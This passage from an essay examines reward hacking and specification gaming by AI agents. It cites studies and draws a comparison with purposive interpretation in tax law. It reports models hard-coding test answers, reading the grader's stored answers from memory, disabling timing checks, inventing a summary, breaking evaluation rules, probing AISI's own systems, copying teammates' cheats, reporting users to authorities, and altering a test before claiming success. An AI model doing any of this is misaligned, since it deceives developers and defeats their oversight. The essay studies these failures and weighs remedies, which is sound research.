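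The rates also depend heavily on the task. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in 0.7% of runs on one collection of software tasks and more than 43 times as often on another. On one task in the second collection, it cheated every time. METR suspects the rate was higher in the second collection partly because o3 could read the whole scoring program, which made the program easier to bypass and may have given o3 the idea.

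### Asking models whether the user wanted the shortcut

Early cases of reward hacking usually looked like misreading, or something simpler. METR cites an AI system that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The system had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant the game to work, so it could not have known it was gaming anything.

Modern language models can recognise that they are gaming a task. In one METR task, o3 had to write a fast program for a particular calculation. Instead it wrote code that searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring system had already worked out, and returned that. It also disabled the mechanism the scorer needed to time the program properly. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

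On some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its cheating was what the user wanted. METR also considers that models may treat its tasks as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge, which would mean they misread the whole exercise rather than one instruction. But when METR presented a task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts. METR cautions that the scenario was somewhat contrived and that o3 could probably tell it was.

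An answer given afterwards shows that a model can judge its conduct, but not that it did so at the time, so evidence from before the act is better. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for such evidence in cybersecurity tasks, in which a model must find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a simulated system. Each task has rules about which systems the model may attack and how. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it tested sometimes broke these rules, for example by searching the internet for the solution. In some cases the model explicitly considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then took it. The Decoder describes two patterns in the examples AISI published. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about a prohibited action and carried it out anyway, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognised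 the rules but made exceptions for itself.

When AISI asked models about their cheating afterwards, they called it wrong less than half the time. They often admitted what they had done but said it was allowed, which AISI thinks may reflect "genuine misunderstanding". These answers aren't a reliable measure of how often models misread the rules, because a model that knew it was breaking a rule may still defend itself when asked, and one that never thought about the rule may agree that it did wrong once the question suggests it.

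### Tasks that nobody can do honestly

A cleaner way to rule out misreading is to set a task that an agent can complete only by cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took existing programming tasks and changed the tests to contradict the written description. For example, the description might ask for a program that recognises prime numbers, while one test requires the program to report that 7 is not prime. The researchers told the agents to follow the description, to stop and explain if a test was flawed, and not to tailor their code to the tests. An agent that passed every test had therefore broken its instructions.

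OpenAI's GPT-5 was counted as gaming the tests in 76% of tasks from large software projects where the researchers had changed a single expected answer. On short programming puzzles with the same kind of change, the rate was 2.9%. A line of code that treats 7 as not prime cannot come from misunderstanding the word "prime". Misreading is more plausible in a large project, because the description may be vague and a test may look like the developer's latest decision. The rate in large projects fell to 54% when two tests contradicted each other and no sensible program could satisfy both, as one would expect if some agents had mistaken the single altered test for a real requirement.

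Zhong and colleagues then gave the agents a phrase they could submit to ask for human help and end the task. GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. An agent has to notice that the tests are faulty before it can use this option sensibly, so the fall suggests that GPT-5 and o3 had often been able to see the conflict and had cheated because they had no acceptable way to fail. The option may also have prompted them to look for a fault they would otherwise have missed.

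This also happens outside programming. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes a task in which a model had to summarise some articles, but the file for one of them was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 opened the checking program, saw that it checked only the format of the answers, and invented a summary of the missing article, even though no reading of "summarise this article" covers an article the model has never seen.

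AISI once misconfigured a cybersecurity test, which left no permitted way to find the hidden text. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems, and set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which 20,111 agents worked on programming problems from ImpossibleBench, each with one wrong test. Every agent had instructions not to special-case test inputs, and to write "ABORT" and explain why if it could not complete the task. In most experiments, the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. In some experiments, they could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which labelled code as accepted if it passed the tests.

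| What the agent had in front of it | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| The task and a sentence saying that code that passes the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A record with a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A record with a cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

The rule and the model were the same throughout, so a fixed inability to understand the rule cannot explain the difference between 7% and 94%. Vaid offers two explanations. One is that agents treat the label "accepted" as permission. They often cited it in their reasoning, and a single sentence about acceptance raised cheating in agents that had seen no cheat. The other is that a teammate's cheat shows the agent how to cheat by giving it working code that passes.

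An agent that takes acceptance as permission may believe that whoever runs the project no longer means the rule seriously. This is a kind of misreading, though it is hard to excuse when the rule is still in the agent's instructions. An agent that only learns a method understands the rule as well as it did before, but now knows a new way to break it. The permission explanation has good support, because copying fell when the record showed that the identical cheat had been rejected. But it cannot explain why a third of agents still cheated after the reviewer had rejected the cheat.

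Cheating also carried over to new problems. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, where the record was empty. The rate was 32% among agents whose first record had also been empty. In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the code of six neighbours without any label. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

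Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments. When shown that a colleague's cheat had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A model can therefore understand a task well enough to cheat, see cheating rewarded, and still follow the purpose of the instruction. Vaid warns that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, since another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

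### How training on scores can produce knowing gaming

Developers train models for tasks like programming largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and a program called a grader scores each attempt, for instance by running tests. Training then makes whatever the model did in the high-scoring attempts more likely. If the grader only runs the three postage tests, a model that stores the three answers scores the same as one that corrects the calculation. If the fault is hard to find, storing the answers will also succeed more often, and training will strengthen that behaviour whether or not the model understood the task.

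A model may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which is more general than learning a few tricks. OpenAI calls this reward-seeking. When the grader rewards what the developer intended, such a model behaves exactly like one that pursues the developer's purpose, so scores do not distinguish the two. They behave differently only when the grader rewards something the developer did not intend.

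In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) created that difference artificially. They used saved versions of o3 from a training run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents implying that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and a second copy on documents implying the reverse. They then gave both copies a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

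| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Later in training, what the model did depended much more on what it believed would score well. This is the clearest evidence that it gamed knowingly, because the promise meant the same thing to both copies, and the late version often acknowledged the choice in its written reasoning. The figures do not measure how often the released o3 breaks promises, because its developers trained it further.

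Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found a similar effect in models that anyone can download. They compared four pairs of models, where the later model in each pair was the earlier one with further training, including reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. In every pair, the later model gamed its task more often across eight settings, three involving coding, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. Part of the increase may reflect skill, because some of the earlier models could not get far enough into the harder tasks to cheat. The researchers could not tell whether the increase came from particular cheats that training rewarded or from the general style of reasoning it encourages.

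Developers also train models to follow instructions and respect users' wishes, but METR points out that its tasks probably resemble the score-based training more closely. That would explain how a model can condemn special-casing in conversation and then do it in a programming task. Developers could penalise the cheats that a monitor detects, but Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that this can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

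### How much gaming each cause explains

The evidence does not show what share of gaming comes from misreading and what share is knowing. One of Vaid's experiments comes closest to separating the two. It added a note to the record saying that the test was known to be faulty, so an agent that had honestly taken the test for a requirement should then have stopped trying to satisfy it. With the note, the share of agents that passed the faulty test fell from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1, from 61% to 32% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and from 95% to 81% for GPT-5.6 Luna. On a simple reading, correcting the misunderstanding removed about half of the cheating in the first two models and little of it in the third. But the agents may also have taken the note as a sign of disapproval, and they had all just seen a successful cheat, so the proportions would not carry over to ordinary work.

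Other findings suggest that better understanding alone would not stop models from gaming rules. If misreading were the main cause, models should game less when they think longer. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that all six models they tested gamed more at a high reasoning setting than at a low one, although the margins of error overlapped for three of them. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and its rate of cheating. Neither result is decisive, because a model that thinks harder or knows more also finds more shortcuts.

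Anthropic examined several incidents from 2026 in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, kept writing that everything it saw was simulated, and Anthropic at first took this as an honest mistake. It then showed fresh copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, without the earlier work, and they were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic now calls this biased reasoning, meaning that a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue its task.

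A model could read a rule's purpose in the same biased way, settling on whichever purpose permits the shortcut. Researchers could adapt Anthropic's method to measure this. In a fresh conversation, they could show a model another agent's special-cased postage program and ask whether the program does what the developer wanted, then give the model the same task and see whether it takes the shortcut. If the model condemns the shortcut in the other agent's work but takes it in its own, misunderstanding the instruction is unlikely to be the reason.

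## What an express rule against gaming adds to purposive reading

Some models condemn a shortcut and take it anyway. This is awkward for anyone who thinks developers need no express rule against gaming, because that view depends on three premises:

- Models read rules by their purpose.
- A model that understands a rule's purpose acts on it.
- The gaming that remains is rare enough to correct case by case.

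If all three hold, an express rule only repeats what the other rules already mean. On a purposive reading, a developer who tells an agent to make her three postage tests pass has asked for a program that prices every parcel correctly. Adding "and do not store the expected answers" would add nothing to her request.

The evidence that models read rules in light of their purpose is fairly good. Purpose affected every model's verdicts in the restaurant experiments, although models can read precise rules very literally. How much gaming remains depends on the model, as Gray Swan's cheating rates show. The weakest premise is that models act on what they understand. OpenAI's o3, for example, cheated on one of METR's tasks although it could tell that the user would not want it to.

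A model that ignores a purpose it understands may ignore a prohibition too, so this weakness alone does not justify an express rule. The rule has to do more than restate the purpose. It could remove doubt about whether a shortcut is allowed, which would matter for the models that defended their cheating to AISI as permitted. It could also specify what a model should do when it cannot finish a task honestly.

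### What developers tell their models

OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec in October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it explained that models must "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" and use judgment where those instructions don't cover a case. According to the new text, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), a model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases its users did not anticipate, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgment with its own. OpenAI wants the model to point out what the user may have overlooked and let the user decide. The same approach applies to instructions from developers and from OpenAI, including the Spec itself.

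OpenAI has also limited how general a purpose its models may rely on. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026 about an earlier version, explains that the goals at the start of the Spec help to resolve ambiguity but are not instructions. Benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, and it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. HMRC lost its main argument in *HFFX* partly because it relied on too general a purpose.

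The October text adds some express rules. According to Mowshowitz, one forbids the model from getting round a restriction through delegation or indirect action, so an agent that may not edit the postage tests may not ask a second agent to edit them either. Another requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless somebody explicitly instructs it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation. This rule addresses a mistake that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 made when it kept writing that real computer systems were simulated. OpenAI's rule leaves a model less room for biased reasoning, because the model must treat the side effects as real even if it believes they are not.

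Anthropic puts more weight on explanation. Its announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, argued that models need to understand why Anthropic wants them to behave in certain ways, because they may apply specific rules badly in situations nobody anticipated. Anthropic kept a few "hard constraints" for especially high stakes. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), it asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. It also warns Claude against reasoning its way towards cheating when it meets an obstacle such as a failed test, and says that reporting failure is better than subverting a safeguard.

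In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models, which it intends to guide development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Under the draft, a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there are no results to judge it by.

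None of the three companies relies on purposive reading alone. In March, OpenAI gave several reasons for writing explicit rules. Some models cannot reliably work out the right behaviour from general principles, and a model rarely has full information about the user's situation. People also need a public standard to judge the model against. This last reason would hold even if the rule had no effect on the model, because a reviewer could cite a ban on storing expected answers without arguing about what the developer wanted.

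A model trying to finish a task could read a list of banned shortcuts as permission to use any shortcut not listed. The banks in *UBS* argued similarly that Parliament had dealt expressly with several kinds of avoidance and must therefore have allowed the rest. A general ban on meeting a task's wording while defeating its purpose leaves no such gap, but the model still has to decide what the purpose is.

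### What instructions against cheating achieve

Some of the experiments on reward hacking already included an express rule. Zhong and colleagues told their agents not to tailor code to the tests, yet GPT-5 often did so in large projects. The researchers also found that the wording of the instructions affected how often agents cheated, but even a clear ban can leave a great deal of cheating.

Vaid's agents all had such a rule too, yet far more of them cheated after reading one sentence about which code was accepted, or after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. These experiments show that other signals can easily outweigh the rule, but they don't show how much cheating it prevented, because it was in place throughout.

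A judge would probably have read the ban and the sentence about acceptance together. The sentence describes how the project checks code, and the ban limits how an agent may write it, so neither cancels the other. The agents seem to have treated the sentence as permission. Reinforcement learning could have the same effect on a much larger scale, because a grader that only runs the tests may train the model to ignore the ban.

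Giving agents an acceptable way to fail can help, as it did when GPT-5 could end a task by asking a human for help. This supports Microsoft's requirement, but this option isn't always enough. Vaid's agents could also stop and explain why, yet nearly all of those that had seen an accepted cheat copied it.

There is less evidence about stating the purpose. When METR told o3 a story about helping scientists, o3 still cheated in most attempts, though it could probably tell that the story was contrived. DiSorbo and colleagues had more success using explanations in training, but they were correcting models that refused too rigidly, not models that cheated.

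A fairer test would give agents the postage task in four versions: on its own, with an explanation that the shop needs the right price for every parcel, with a ban on storing answers, and with both. If the explanation reduced cheating as much as the ban did, many of the agents had probably misunderstood the task. If only the ban reduced cheating, they had probably understood the purpose but not treated it as binding. If neither worked, the developer would have to change the training or the checking.

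### Judging one's own case

Caputo compares models to judges and training data to precedent, since both models and judges apply past patterns to new cases. The comparison fits how a model reads a rule, but not its position when it applies the rule to itself.

| | Court in a tax case | Model choosing its own action | Separate reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake in the result | None | May score better by taking the shortcut | None, if its score does not depend on approving the work |
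| Arguments it considers | The taxpayer's and HMRC's | Its own | Both sides', if the developer supplies them |
| When it decides | After the transaction | Before it acts | Usually after the work, ideally before anyone uses it |
| Reasons | Published, and a guide for later courts | Possibly written down, but no guide for later cases | Can give them to the developer |
| Appeal | To a higher court | None | To a person or another reviewer |

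An agent deciding whether its own shortcut is acceptable is in the taxpayer's position, as if UBS had been the final judge of whether its FTSE 100 condition was a genuine restriction. Even if the bank's lawyers had read Chapter 2 by its purpose as carefully as Lord Reed did, they would still have had a strong reason to prefer a different answer.

This difference also affects what an express rule can do. The GAAR gives HMRC and the tribunals the power to cancel a tax advantage. A sentence in a specification gives nobody that power. It is only an instruction not to game the rule, addressed to the model that might do so. A similar letter from Parliament to the designers of tax schemes would have achieved little. It might have persuaded those who honestly thought their schemes were within the purpose of the law, but the others already knew that theirs were not.

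A separate reviewer is closer to the court. A developer could give a second model the instruction and the finished postage program, and ask it what the tests were for and whether the program calculates prices or only returns stored ones. The reviewer could then reject the work. A reviewer that only reran the three tests would be like a judge who reads a statute literally, and would pass the program. In Vaid's results, agents cheated much less often when a reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, which suggests that rejection also influences other agents.

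Reviewers can misread rules too. The five judge models that He and colleagues tested often disagreed about whether an answer complied with a principle. Courts limit such disagreement through appeals and precedent, and the researchers point out that AI training has no comparable safeguards. As partial substitutes, OpenAI publishes examples of answers that do and don't comply with the Spec, and tests whether its models interpret the Spec as it intended. But Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples are too easy, because several considerations point to the same answer. An example in which a rule's words conflict with its purpose, like the service dog at the restaurant, would be more useful as a precedent.

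Timing is harder to fix. The Supreme Court ruled on the UBS scheme twelve years after the bank awarded the shares, and HMRC could still collect the tax. A reviewer can reject a postage program before the shop uses it, but cannot restore a file that an agent has deleted from another team's store, as happened in one of Gray Swan's scenarios. If an action can't be reversed, the safeguard has to work beforehand. An express prohibition may help, but not giving the agent permission to delete other teams' files would be safer, because that doesn't depend on how the agent interprets its instructions.

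### When the model substitutes its own purpose

Telling a model to look for the purpose can also make it overreach, as GPT-4 did when it shut a couple in a lift to protect them from a virus. He and his colleagues give another example, from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. The model sometimes tried to report users to the authorities when it detected something "egregiously immoral", although Anthropic had not explicitly told it to. The researchers suggest that a vague principle about reducing long-term risks to humanity could encourage such behaviour, but acknowledge that the link is hard to prove.

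Overreach can be much less dramatic. Suppose the developer's third test expects £12 for a 5-kilogram parcel, but her formula gives £11. One agent stores £12 and passes the test. Another concludes that she made a mistake, changes the test to £11 and reports that everything works. The second agent has thought about the purpose and may well be right, but the shop might have introduced a £1 surcharge for heavy parcels. The agent should correct the calculation, leave the test alone and tell her that the test conflicts with her formula. OpenAI's text on leaving decisions to the user implies the same.

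Lord Reed could not ask the Parliament of 2003 why it had exempted restricted shares, so he had to infer the reason from explanatory notes and earlier Acts. A model working as an agent has an advantage over a court because it can often ask the person who gave an instruction why they gave it. But an agent that checks every detail is not much use, and one that works overnight may get no answer until morning. If it can easily undo a step, it could make a reasonable guess and report it, but otherwise it should stop.

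An express rule against gaming needs to be read with the same care. In *Burlington*, the Court of Appeal considered an anti-abuse clause that, on HMRC's reading, would have denied the treaty's tax exemption to investors who used it for its intended purpose. Suppose an agent under Microsoft's draft rule finds that software it needs is unavailable and writes a short replacement. It has worked around an obstacle without breaking or evading any rule, and giving up would help nobody. But if the agent lacked permission to open a file and copied the contents from somewhere else, it would be working around a restriction that somebody had probably imposed for a reason.
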